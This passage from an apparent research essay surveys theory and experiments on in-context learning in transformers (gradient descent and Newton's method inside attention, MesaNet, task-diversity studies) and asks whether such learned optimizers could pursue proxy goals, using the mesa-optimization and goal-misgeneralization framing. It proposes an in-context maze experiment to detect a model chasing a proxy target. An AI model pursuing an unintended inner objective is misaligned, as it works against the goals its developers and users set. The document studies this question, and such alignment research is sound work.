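layers. It needs only attention layers, with at most three attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel) in each. The theorem assumes that inputs and solutions stay within fixed bounds, set by Bₓ and B_w, and that the inputs do not vary far more in some directions than in others. The number κ measures this unevenness. Bai and colleagues also swap the softmax for a simpler function. When κ is 2, by this formula, a tenfold reduction in error takes about nine more layers.

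They also show that, given N examples of noisy linear data in d dimensions with noise variance σ², a suitable transformer's error exceeds that of the best linear model by an amount that shrinks like dσ²/N, up to logarithmic factors. Statisticians already know that no method can improve on this rate. If only s of the d inputs matter, the excess shrinks like σ² s log(d)/N instead. With 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, s log(d) is about 35, so the transformer needs far fewer examples than it would if all 1,000 inputs mattered.

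Another of their results comes close to the 2019 question. They trained a single transformer on regression problems with two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5, which call for different values of λ. The model came close to the best possible error on both, while ridge regression with any fixed λ could not. One of their theoretical constructions does this by running ridge regression with several values of λ, testing each result on held-out examples from the prompt, and using the best one. Each λ defines a different function to minimize, so the constructed transformer selects its own inner objective for each prompt.

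A reader of *Risks from Learned Optimization* would surely want to know how the selection could go wrong. Bai and colleagues instead compare it with "what a statistician can do in real life" and measure how close its error comes to the optimum. Both reactions are reasonable. In the construction, the model selects whichever objective best predicts the held-back examples, so the selection serves the base objective whenever those examples are representative of the data.

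Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues about which algorithm trained transformers run. Their candidate is an iterative form of Newton's method, which solves least squares by repeatedly improving an estimate of an inverse matrix:

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − Mₖ S Mₖ.

Here S summarizes how the inputs vary, and M approaches the inverse of S. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 1² + 2² = 5, so the target for M is 1/5, or 0.2. Starting from a guess of 0.1, the formula gives 0.15, then 0.1875, then about 0.1992. Each iteration squares the fraction of the target that is missing, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 only halves its error each time, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

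To see which pattern a transformer follows, Fu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type model on linear regression and read out a prediction after every layer. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient steps. The transformer also handled inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others, which greatly slow gradient descent but hardly affect Newton's method. They also proved that a transformer can run k iterations of Newton's method with k layers plus a fixed number of extra ones. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for logistic regression, where the model predicts a category instead of a number.

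The evidence against plain gradient descent in deep models is good. The evidence for Newton's method is weaker, because Fu and colleagues mostly compare predictions and errors, and they acknowledge later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method. This dispute is about how the inner process reaches its goal, and it hardly matters for inner alignment because both methods have the same goal of minimizing squared error.

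### The best weights, and the weights training finds

An architecture that can represent an algorithm may not learn it. Ahn et al. and Mahankali et al. independently asked which weights give a single linear attention layer the lowest possible training loss when the hidden rule and the inputs are drawn from Gaussian distributions. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, those weights implement the construction above, one step of gradient descent on squared error.

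Ahn and colleagues also worked out the best step size. For n noiseless examples in d dimensions, it is

η = 1/(n + d + 1)

on the summed loss. For two examples in one dimension this gives 0.25, not far from the 0.2 in the example. The formula also makes it possible to calculate how good the best single layer is. As a fraction of the error from always answering 0, its average error comes to (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, that is 21/61, or about 0.34, whereas the full transformer of Garg and colleagues reached 0.0006. So the optimal one-layer model is still a poor one, and this gives theorists a good reason to study depth and speed.

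When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, which rescales the gradient in each direction. This rescaling is built into the trained weights and suits the training inputs. The results are weaker for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues identified the best weights of a two-layer model only under restrictions, and they proved only that certain weights at which the loss is flat correspond to several preconditioned steps in models with more layers.

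Mahankali and colleagues rewrote the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the linear model that the layer implicitly fits and the ridge regression solution. The layer cannot match ridge regression exactly, because that requires inverting a matrix, so the loss is lowest when the layer computes the closest approximation it can. They then changed the task so that the labels came from a non-linear function, such as a neural network with random weights. The best layer still took one step toward fitting a linear model.

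No other setting of the layer's weights would achieve a lower training loss, even though the inner process appears mismatched to the data, fitting one kind of rule when the data follow another. Mahankali and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, which probably keeps the layer from using more complex structure in the labels. The layer lacks the capacity for anything better, whereas a proxy objective in the 2019 sense competes with the intended objective and does equally well in training.

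Even when theorists know the best weights for a transformer, training might not reach them, because the loss is not convex in those weights and gradient descent could in principle get stuck. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that Ahn and colleagues characterized the best weights without proving that training converges to them, and credits another group with a convergence proof for linear attention.

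Zheng and colleagues proved convergence in a setting closer to language modeling, where the model predicts each next element of a sequence. Each sequence follows a hidden rule, xₜ₊₁ = W xₜ, where W rotates every coordinate in the complex plane without changing its size. If the coordinates of the first element are independent with mean zero, and training starts from weights with a particular diagonal pattern, a linear attention layer converges to performing one step of gradient descent on least squares. If every sequence instead starts with a vector of ones, the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent, and their simulations suggest it performs a preconditioned version.

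They also proved that the learned optimizer can fail badly. When the first element comes from a Gaussian distribution, the model's predictions average one fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence is. The reason is again that one step size has to serve every prompt. A coordinate that starts at r keeps that size throughout. In a long sequence, one gradient step from zero gives the correct next value multiplied by ar², where a is the step size stored in the weights. The prediction would be right if a were 1/r², but r differs between sequences. Training therefore looks for the compromise that minimizes

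E[r²(1 − ar²)²],

which is a = E[r⁴]/E[r⁶]. For a Gaussian with variance σ², the two averages are 3σ⁴ and 15σ⁶, so a = 1/(5σ²), and the multiplier ar² averages 1/5. Large values of r dominate the loss, which pushes the step size far down for everyone else. If instead every sequence starts with a single non-zero coordinate of fixed size c, then a = 1/c² suits all of them, and the predictions converge to the truth. Simulations with 10,000 sequences in five dimensions agreed with both results.

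Zheng and colleagues treat the failure as a limit on capability and suggest studying more layers, more attention heads and softmax attention. They end their discussion of limitations and social impact by calling the work mainly theoretical and writing that "we do not see a direct social impact of our theory". Authors often write such statements because a conference expects one, so the remark may not reflect much thought, but it is still striking in a paper with "mesa-optimization" in its title.

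The questions have changed little since. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* extends earlier convergence results to softmax attention. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes the training of a linear attention layer from very small initial weights and finds that, in the limit, the layer learns only how strongly to scale its inputs along fixed directions. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes the regression task by the number of different training tasks, the number of examples in each prompt and the input dimension. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies classification.

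*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) moves furthest from regression. Its inner algorithms are SARSA and actor-critic, two standard methods for using rewards to improve an agent's actions. Earlier work in this line had only evaluated a fixed policy. A model that improves a policy inside its forward pass looks much more like the agent in the maze, and a reader could naturally ask which reward it pursues. But the paper presents its advance as the step from evaluation to improvement, along with a proof that training converges, so its questions are still about representation and training.

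### From finding an optimizer to building one

Some of these researchers soon set out to improve the learned optimizer. In the discussion of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues already suggested replacing the single gradient step in an attention layer with the full solution of the regression problem, in the hope of a more efficient architecture. They built this layer, which they called the mesa-layer, for version 1 of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They regard mesa-optimization as desirable and justify that view only by the resulting performance.

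In each attention head, the mesa-layer computes

Ŵₜ = arg min over W of ½ Σ ‖vₜ′ − W kₜ′‖² + (1/2λ)‖W‖², summed over t′ from 1 to t,

and applies the result to the current query. The keys k act as inputs, the values v as labels, and the last term keeps W small. The minimum has an explicit formula,

Ŵₜ = (Σ vₜ′kₜ′ᵀ)(Σ kₜ′kₜ′ᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹,

and without the inverse matrix, it reduces to linear attention. The inverse removes the trouble with the step size. In the one-dimensional example, and ignoring the small penalty, the formula divides Σ yᵢxᵢ by Σ xᵢ². The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) give 10/5 = 2, and (1, 2) and (3, 6) give 20/10 = 2, so the layer predicts 6 for the query in both cases. A single gradient step gave 6 and 12.

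von Oswald and colleagues also tried the layer in small language models, with softmax attention in the first layer and mesa-layers after it. The two-layer version essentially matched a transformer with softmax attention throughout, and the four-layer version came close. They were careful to add that this does not establish that ordinary transformers perform mesa-optimization. The layer was also slow to train, because it had to process a sequence one step at a time.

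*MesaNet* removes that bottleneck and scales the idea up to a billion weights, which is small for a language model today. It minimizes a similar function,

½ Σ ζₜₜ′ ‖vₜ′ − Φkₜ′‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ),

in which Φ is the temporary linear model, the factors ζ let older tokens fade, and Λ sets the strength of the penalty. An iterative solver called the conjugate gradient method finds the minimum, and training can run it for many positions in parallel. MesaNet is a recurrent model, meaning that it carries a memory of fixed size through the text, whereas a transformer's memory grows with every token. The experiments trained it, several other recurrent models and a transformer on the same 50 billion tokens.

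| Benchmark group, accuracy in percent | *MesaNet* | Transformer | Best recurrent model without mesa-layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that benefits from a long context | 45.03 | 45.54 | 44.84 |
| Reasoning that needs little context | 50.49 | 51.62 | 51.58 |
| Recalling information from the input | 41.79 | 52.27 | 40.46 |
| Unscrambling words, with 100 examples in the prompt | 10.10 | 6.98 | 8.90 |

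MesaNet outperforms the other recurrent models on three of the four groups, and it beats the transformer at learning to unscramble words from examples. But it trails the transformer by more than ten points on recall, where a fixed-size memory is a handicap. It also trails at translation from examples. At about 400 million weights, MesaNet scored 3.83 on a standard measure of translation quality and the transformer scored 5.89.

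The other drawback is that the solver needs extra computation for every token. It takes 30 steps by default, though stopping once the answer is accurate enough brings the average down to about nine without hurting performance. People who design architectures routinely deal with drawbacks like these. They treat an inner optimizer as a component and judge it by whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

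### How much of the alignment question this already answers

Research aims explain quite well why these papers stop where they do, but they don't explain why going further would be hard. Comparing a mesa-objective with the base objective requires first working out what the mesa-objective is, and the papers above have done this in unusual detail. For the one-layer regression model, they give a formula for the trained model's output on any prompt. With that formula, testing the model against a rival objective would take no new theory and very little computing power.

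*MesaNet* shows the gap even more clearly. Hubinger and colleagues worried about models in which nobody had written the optimizer or its objective. In MesaNet, people wrote the optimizer, while training sets the keys and values, which determine what each head has to fit. The paper connects this to the 2019 work, noting that training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves". Researchers can inspect these objectives because they are explicit least-squares problems.

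The MesaNet researchers inspected their model's learned objectives. Under the heading "Mesa objectives differ widely across heads and layers", they measured how hard each one was to optimize. In every layer, one or two heads had objectives that became harder to optimize as the text got longer, while the rest stayed easy. The researchers used this finding to argue for giving the harder objectives more solver steps. I can't think of better evidence that researchers' aims matter here, since they had access to the learned objectives and asked how much computation it would take to optimize them.

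It is less clear how to test MesaNet for alignment. A single head fits keys to values, and its output passes through many other layers before it becomes a prediction. The head's objective can differ from the training loss without anything being wrong. Someone would first have to say which combinations of these small objectives count as an objective of the whole model, a problem that does not arise for a single layer that fits a line.

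It is also somewhat circular to explain a missing question by saying that researchers were asking others. Researchers change their aims when they have a reason to. The same group went from discovering gradient descent inside a transformer to building a better optimizer in about a year, because they expected a better optimizer to produce better models. Researchers would also need to expect some benefit from testing for a divergent objective, and in linear regression it is not obvious what other objective a model that fits the examples could have.

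## Why regression tasks leave little room for a proxy goal

A proxy objective is hard to find in the standard version of in-context linear regression, for much the same reasons that theorists like the task.

### A task with a known best answer

Letey and colleagues write that in-context regression is "simple enough to admit explicit analyses" while still showing differences between architectures. Researchers can generate as many prompts as they want, so a model never has to see the same problem twice. They can also often calculate a model's error instead of estimating it. For example, Letey and colleagues worked out what happens to a linear attention model when the inputs in a prompt resemble their neighbors. If the query is unrelated to the examples and the resemblance is not too strong, ℓ such examples are worth only

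ℓ_eff = ℓ (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the noise variance and k₂ measures the resemblance (it equals 1 when there is none). With ρ = 1 and k₂ = 3, a prompt with 40 examples is as useful as one with 20 independent examples. Nobody has a formula like this for ordinary text.

For the question of proxies, it matters most that researchers know the best possible predictor. Suppose that the inputs, the hidden vector w and the noise are all Gaussian, with variance 1 for each coordinate of w and variance σ² for the noise. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, derive the best predictor in two steps. Write S for everything the model sees, that is, the examples and the query input. For any prediction f(S) of the label y,

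E[(f(S) − y)² | S] = (f(S) − E[y | S])² + Var(y | S).

The model cannot affect the last term, so its best prediction is E[y | S], the average label given the prompt.

The second step is to find that average. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a candidate w, given the examples, is proportional to

exp(−(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² − ½‖w‖²).

This is a Gaussian in w, so its mean is also its peak, the w that minimizes Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + σ²‖w‖². That is ridge regression with the noise variance σ² as the penalty. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with σ² = 0.25, w is 10/5.25, or about 1.90, slightly below the least-squares answer of 2.

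This derivation doesn't depend on the model being a transformer. Any model that reaches the minimum of the training loss makes the same predictions as ridge regression, however it computes them.

### What training behavior leaves open

By the first equation, a model's average loss over prompts exceeds the minimum by exactly the mean squared gap between its predictions and those of ridge regression. If the excess is 0.01, the typical gap is about 0.1. An inner objective that led to noticeably different answers on ordinary prompts would therefore raise the loss, and training would tend to remove it.

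Several objectives can lead to the same answers. One model might minimize squared error plus a penalty, as the formula for ridge regression suggests. Another might average over all the candidate vectors, weighted by their probability, without searching for anything. A third might choose the prediction with the smallest expected error on the query. We can't tell from good behavior in training which of these processes a model runs, or whether it has an inner objective at all, but the ambiguity is harmless because all three make the same predictions on every prompt.

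Trouble requires an objective that matches ridge regression on the prompts that training produces and differs on others. In the maze of Hubinger and colleagues, this was possible because redness and doors always occurred together. The coordinates of the standard regression inputs vary independently, and they vary in every direction, so no feature can stand in for another. (Setting one coordinate to zero in every training prompt, as in the earlier example, would create an opening.)

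In theory, the standard regression task leaves no room for a proxy goal. With Gaussian data and noisy labels, every region of possible prompts has nonzero probability. A model that exactly minimized the expected training loss, and whose predictions varied continuously with the prompt, would therefore have to agree with ridge regression on every prompt of the training length.

Real models only get close to the minimum loss, and very rare prompts have almost no effect on that loss. For example, a prompt with 40 examples in 20 dimensions contains 800 input coordinates. If each coordinate has variance 1, their squares add up to about 800, with a standard deviation of 40. Doubling all the inputs raises the sum to about 3,200, which is 60 standard deviations above the average. Training will never produce such a prompt, so it puts no real constraint on how the model responds to one.

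The sequences in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* also leave little room for a mismatch during training. Von Oswald and colleagues drew a new hidden rule for every sequence, so a model can't reach the minimum loss by memorizing a single rule. They describe the learned algorithm as inference "under the correct Bayesian prior and likelihood function". To find a mismatch, researchers have to go outside the training distribution, and they have done this in several ways.

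### Inputs unlike the training inputs

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, studied a single layer of linear attention. They proved that, from suitable starting weights, training reaches the lowest loss such a layer can achieve, and they calculated what the trained layer does with a new prompt of M examples:

ŷ = x_query · Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The matrix Γ is stored in the weights and reflects the training inputs. If those inputs had covariance I, meaning uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and the training prompts were long, then Γ is close to I. The layer then estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ. This works because yᵢxᵢ = xᵢ(xᵢ·w), and xᵢxᵢᵀ averages to I.

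If the test inputs are c times as large, xᵢxᵢᵀ averages to c²I instead, and the layer's estimate is c²w. For example, inputs with covariance 4I are twice as large, so the layer returns 4w. In one dimension with w = 3, the inputs 1 and −1 have labels 3 and −3, and multiplying each input by its label gives 3, the correct weight. The inputs 2 and −2 have labels 6 and −6, and the same multiplication gives 12. Least squares would divide by the average squared input, 4, and get 3 again. The layer cannot do this division, so its estimate stays at 12 even with more examples.

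This is the fixed step size problem from the previous section, but here more examples cannot fix it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer does not run least squares, even though its predictions can look similar. They note that Garg and colleagues had also seen full transformers fail on rescaled inputs. The same formula shows that, when the prompt is long, it is harmless to give the hidden vector any length, add noise to the labels, or draw the query from a different distribution than the examples.

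A natural remedy is to vary the scale of the inputs during training. Zhang and colleagues drew the variance λ of each coordinate from an exponential distribution with mean 1. In long prompts, the layer's estimate of that coordinate of w is then aλ times the true value, where a is one number stored in the weights, and the loss is lowest at

a = E[λ²]/E[λ³] = 2/6 = 1/3.

The answer is a third of the correct value for a coordinate with variance 1, correct for one with variance 3, and twice the correct value for one with variance 6. More varied training does not help a layer that cannot adjust to each prompt.

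Larger models did better. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-type transformers on 20-dimensional regression. Models trained only on identity covariance handled randomly varying covariances at the usual overall scale, but failed when the covariance was multiplied by 4 or 9. Training on varied covariances improved the results at larger scales, though the models still did worse than least squares when the covariance was multiplied by 9.

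This looks like a failure of competence. The layer lacks an operation that the task requires, and the problem shrinks in models that have more layers and more varied training. Someone determined to find a proxy objective could still point out that the layer's estimate exactly minimizes

J(W) = ½‖W‖² − W·(1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

where W is the temporary linear model. When xᵢxᵢᵀ averages to I, J(W) differs from the average squared error (with the usual factor of ½) only by a constant, and at other scales the two functions have different minima. So J agrees with the intended objective on the training data and departs from it elsewhere, as a proxy should. But one can write a function like this for almost any formula, so its existence tells us little about the model. The 2019 definition asks for a system that represents its objective and searches for good solutions, and a layer that computes one average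 does not search.

Softmax attention can fail on new inputs too. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a one-layer model whose inputs come from a fixed set of K perpendicular unit vectors. The layer can answer a query by copying the label of the examples with the same vector, and it learns to attend to those examples during training. If the test vectors are perpendicular to all the training vectors, its learned weights don't favor any example, so it attends to all of them equally and averages their labels. By their formula, its error is then (K − 1)/K of the error from always answering 0, or 90% when K is 10.

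Even test vectors from the same subspace can cause this, because a vector that points along the average of the training vectors also gets evenly spread attention. Deng and colleagues then trained the model further on the new inputs and found that its performance on the old ones sometimes got worse and sometimes improved. In none of these cases does the model hit another target instead.

Models don't always fail on new inputs. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* proves a guarantee for a model that applies one trained layer repeatedly, covering test inputs from log-concave distributions, a broad family that includes Gaussians. The inner algorithm uses the gradient's direction but not its length, which probably makes it less sensitive to the kind of rescaling that causes a fixed step size to fail.

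### False training pairs

In the other failure, described earlier, the next-element predictors of von Oswald and colleagues did worse than they should have on regression prompts because the models' inner process fits every pair of neighboring elements. In training, each element of a sequence was a fixed orthogonal matrix W* (a rotation or reflection) times the previous element, plus noise. For the regression test, the researchers used such a matrix to label independent Gaussian inputs, yᵢ = W*xᵢ, and gave a seven-layer transformer the data in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on.

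In one dimension, an orthogonal matrix is either 1 or −1. If w = −1 and the inputs are 1 and −2, the sequence is 1, −1, −2, 2, which contains three pairs of neighbors.

| Pair (input, target) | Does the rule y = −x link them? | Input × target | Input squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | Yes | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | No, the first label and the second input are unrelated | 2 | 1 |
| (−2, 2) | Yes | −4 | 4 |

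Least squares on all three pairs gives −3/6 = −0.5. On the two true pairs alone, it gives −5/5 = −1, which is correct.

Long prompts lead to the same shrinkage. Every label also serves as an input, paired with the next x as its target, although the two are unrelated. These false pairs pull the estimate toward zero, the best guess for an unrelated target, while the true pairs pull it toward W*. The two kinds of pairs are about equally common, and multiplying by W* preserves a vector's length, so least squares ends up at W*/2. The model then predicts half of each correct answer, and its squared error levels off at about a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

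Von Oswald and colleagues trace the problem in the trained transformer to the early layers, which bind each element to the one before it. They trained their separator token by prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains part of its input instead, here on the regression loss. The token reduced the error considerably. A trained prefix at the start of the prompt helped further, mainly with the first few examples.

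It is not obvious why one token should be enough. In plain least squares, a separator of zeros would remove the random errors caused by unrelated targets, but the estimate would still shrink toward one half because each label would become an input with a target of zero. If the trained token does better, it must also change how the early layers pair tokens.

### A wrong target or a wrong assumption

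Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. At first sight, the false pairs fit this description. A model could aim to fit all neighboring pairs, or only those that belong together. In the training sequences one rule links all neighbors, so these aims coincide, much like seeking doors and seeking red things. In a regression prompt the two aims differ, and the model competently continues to fit all the neighbors. This target is specific enough that we can predict the wrong answer in advance, which was −0.5 in the example. The layer that returns 4w does not competently pursue any such alternative target.

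There is a good case against this reading, though. A statistician who got −0.5 from a spreadsheet would suspect that the rows were misaligned and that least squares had worked correctly on the wrong data. They would not conclude that least squares had been pursuing the wrong goal.

The base objective is a more serious problem for this reading. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the model to predict the next element and tried it on regression afterwards. On a regression prompt, the model must also predict xᵢ₊₁ from yᵢ, which is hopeless. In long prompts, the single linear rule with the lowest next-element error, counting these predictions, is W*/2, which is where the inner process ends up. So the process still does as well on the base objective as any single linear rule can. The mismatch is between the base objective and what the experimenters now want from the model, whereas inner alignment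 concerns the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

A better next-element predictor would use a different rule at every second step, because those steps are unpredictable. The model instead applies one rule to all neighbors, which reflects a wrong assumption about the data. That assumption explains the numbers without a rival objective. The false pairs are still the closest that these regression experiments come to goal misgeneralization, because the inner process works correctly but produces an unintended result.

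### Training on only some of the tasks

The experiments so far changed the inputs or the format of the prompt. Raventós and colleagues instead limited the hidden rules that the model sees in training, which gives the training loss and the intended task different best solutions. In their opening paragraph, they cite *Risks from Learned Optimization* and call in-context learning "mysterious, and potentially harmful" because nobody builds the learning algorithm into the model. They then ask whether models can solve new tasks, but don't return to the potential harm.

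They drew M hidden vectors once and used only those in training, with eight dimensions and up to 16 noisy examples per prompt. The predictor that minimizes the training loss now has a different form. It weights each of the M vectors by how well it fits the examples and averages them:

ŵ = Σⱼ pⱼ w⁽ʲ⁾, with pⱼ proportional to exp(−(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w⁽ʲ⁾·xᵢ)²).

Suppose the only training vectors, in one dimension, are 1 and 4, and the noise variance is 0.25. A prompt with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follows a new rule, w = 2. The total squared error is 5 for w = 1 and 20 for w = 4, so a predictor that weights the training vectors by how well they fit puts practically all the weight on 1, and more examples of the new rule will not change that. Ridge regression gives 1.90 and gets closer to 2 as examples accumulate. With enough examples, the two predictors give nearly the same answers on prompts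 from the training set, but they disagree about new rules.

With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformers behaved like the first predictor, which amounts to recognizing a known task. With more, they moved toward ridge regression. With 2¹⁴ vectors (about 16,000) or fewer, training on more prompts per vector eventually made the models specialize in the training vectors. With 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) or more, it made them more like ridge regression, although the first predictor would have had a lower training loss.

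They checked whether the models above the threshold needed more training. Smaller models had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² vectors, and it stayed there when training ran four times as long. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. Among small models, more capacity raised it.

This result fits the inner-alignment vocabulary poorly. The models above the threshold fall short on the base objective because their training loss is higher than it could be. But the designers wanted a model that handles every linear rule, and a perfect minimizer of the base objective would have been worse at that. The departure from the base objective is also not clearly a case of a different mesa-objective, since both predictors target a small squared error and differ in which rules they treat as possible.

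In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used an angle to control which rules were left out of training. Each rule was defined by a hidden ten-dimensional vector of length 1. In training, all the vectors lay within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, forming a cap on a sphere. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the trained models did well on rules inside the cap and worse on rules outside it. Above that, they did about equally well on the whole sphere, including on vectors nearly opposite the center of the cap. With noisy labels, the change came at about 135 degrees.

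The missing region is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap covers about 94 percent of the sphere's surface, and a 135-degree cap covers more than 99 percent. The narrowly trained models are in a way more surprising, because they generalized somewhat beyond a 45-degree cap, which covers less than 1 percent of the surface.

The best predictor for rules inside the cap gives no probability to any rule outside it, so it can't generalize beyond the cap. Goddard and colleagues point out that the transformers do better than this predictor on outside rules because they fail to match it. They also varied both the angle and the number of training vectors across 480 models and found three regimes: fitting only the training vectors, generalizing within the cap, and generalizing everywhere. One of their reasons for the work is "to build trust in models", which is close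 to a safety motive, but they call the problem domain generalization.

More training can also make a model lose its ability to generalize. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model can predict the next state by memorizing the K chains, working out which one produced the sequence, and looking up its probabilities. It can also count what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for new chains too. The models memorized when K was small and generalized when it was large. For intermediate K, they first learned to generalize, then lost this ability as further training reduced the loss. Generalization lasted longer for larger K in this range.

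Gibson and colleagues also replaced the signals between parts of the network with their averages, one connection at a time, to find out which connections each strategy uses. Memorizing and generalizing relied on different circuits. The researchers specified rival strategies in advance, tested them on new chains, and located them inside the model, all of which an inner-alignment experiment would need to do. But the rivals are two ways of predicting the next state, so the study doesn't compare two goals that a model could have.

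### Tasks that would leave more room

Regression prompts contain the correct answer for every example. With enough examples, a model can identify the target whatever it tends to assume, and a process that fits those examples has little room to pursue a different goal. Researchers also measure performance on regression with a single number, the prediction error, which doesn't separate the model's skill from its goal. In a maze, by contrast, an observer can record separately how efficiently the agent moves and where it goes.

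In-context reinforcement learning would restore that separation. The prompt contains a record of past observations, actions and rewards, and the model uses it to improve its choices while its weights stay fixed. A version of the 2019 maze could include several attempts at the same maze in each prompt, with the rewarded door always red in training. The test mazes would contain blue doors and red objects that are not doors, and only the doors would give a reward.

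A model that maximizes the reward in its record might try a red object first, receive nothing, and move on to the doors. A model that pursues red objects would keep taking short routes to them even as the record filled with zeros. A reward-maximizing model could also switch slowly if it had a strong prior that red objects provide reward. But the prior's influence should fade as failures accumulate, so experimenters could lengthen the record and see whether the behavior changes. The standard regression task has no comparable conflict, because a model that ignored the labels would already have a high training loss.

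Letey and colleagues call for theory that goes beyond linear regression to "richer sequential and dynamical tasks", because real data have such structure. These tasks could also make a proxy objective possible, but they are harder to analyze. A maze with rare rewards and several attempts, for example, usually has no short formula for the best policy or its expected reward. A researcher who moved to such a task could no longer compare a trained model with ridge regression as the known best answer, which is the easiest way to check what the model has learned.

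## The view that these models have no goals to misalign

A researcher may also think that a network that fits lines has no goals, so there is no point in looking for a rival objective, in a maze or anywhere else. This is the strongest case for leaving the inner-alignment framing out of papers on in-context learning. Other people argue that the network has the right objective, or that whatever it has is harmless. The network can't both have the right objective and have none, but any one of these three claims would be enough reason to leave the framing out if it were true.

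### An objective that matches the training loss

The claim that these models have the right objective comes from version 1 of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, where von Oswald and colleagues write that the mesa-objective coincides with the base objective.

The agreement here is stronger than in the maze because both objectives measure the same kind of error. Even on the false pairs, the inner process kept reducing next-element error, which is all that training rewarded.

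The claim therefore holds up well for these models. But it depends on having a formula for the inner objective to compare with the training loss, and nobody has one for a language model.

### A loss that nobody can swap

The claim that there is no objective comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. Soon after *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* appeared, a post there, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, summarized it. The commenter davidad thought the summary buried the main news, which was "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

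Another commenter, nostalgebraist, disagreed, arguing that these transformers don't represent their objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. They are less like a program that can differentiate any function you give it than like one that computes a single fixed function, which happens to be the derivative of something. They contain the gradient step for squared error but cannot take the gradient of anything else, so they are not retargetable, meaning that nobody can swap the objective and keep the search procedure. Without the requirement of an explicit objective, nostalgebraist wrote, calling something an optimizer is "vacuous", because for any program you can find a function that its behavior maximizes.

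To see what a swap would change, suppose a prompt has three examples, all with the input 1, whose labels are 1, 2 and 9. The model has to choose one number w to predict all three labels.

| Loss to minimize | Best w |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 4, the mean |
| Sum of absolute errors | 2, the median |
| Largest single error | 5, halfway between 1 and 9 |

A retargetable optimizer could return any of these answers, depending on the loss it received, but the trained network can only move toward 4. Starting from w = 0, a gradient step on squared error sums yᵢxᵢ, which linear attention can do. A step on absolute error sums sign(yᵢ)xᵢ, and a linear attention layer has no operation that extracts a sign.

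Later work supports the objection in a way that nostalgebraist did not mention. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, studied classification, where each label yᵢ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The usual loss for such tasks is cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct class a low probability. A linear model with zero weights gives each of C classes the probability 1/C, and after one gradient step on n examples its scores for a query x are

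(η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − 1/C)(xᵢ·x).

The 1/C term shifts the scores of all classes by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. What remains is

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

Apart from scale, a linear attention layer computes this sum when it takes one gradient step on squared error. The same weights in a single layer therefore take a step on two different losses, and nothing inside the layer determines which is its objective. The ambiguity would shrink in a deeper network, since the two losses lead to different second steps.

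Hubinger and colleagues anticipated the objection that talk of a system's objectives can be empty. They distinguish the mesa-objective, which a system actively uses in its search, from a "behavioral objective", which an observer could infer from what the system does. They write that even a brick has a behavioral objective, though it may only assign a score of 1 to what the brick actually does. They consider such an objective neither interesting nor useful, which is close to nostalgebraist's complaint. They also admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, so they did not treat their definition as final.

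The retargetability requirement has problems, though. A programmer who writes the least-squares update by hand, as one line of code, hasn't represented the loss anywhere either, and most people would still call the program gradient descent. Also, what the inner process minimizes depends on the data as well as the squared-error formula. A prompt with new labels moves the minimum, and in that sense every prompt retargets the network.

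A fixed objective would be no safer than one that can be swapped. The maze agent that seeks red things would be just as much of a problem if nobody could redirect it. Saying that it seeks red things is useful because this predicts its routes through mazes nobody has tried yet. For a one-layer regression model, the formula for the output already predicts everything, so describing an objective adds nothing. For that reason, nostalgebraist seems right about the single layer, but the argument is weaker for deep networks that reduce the same error step by step.

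### Fitting data and pursuing consequences

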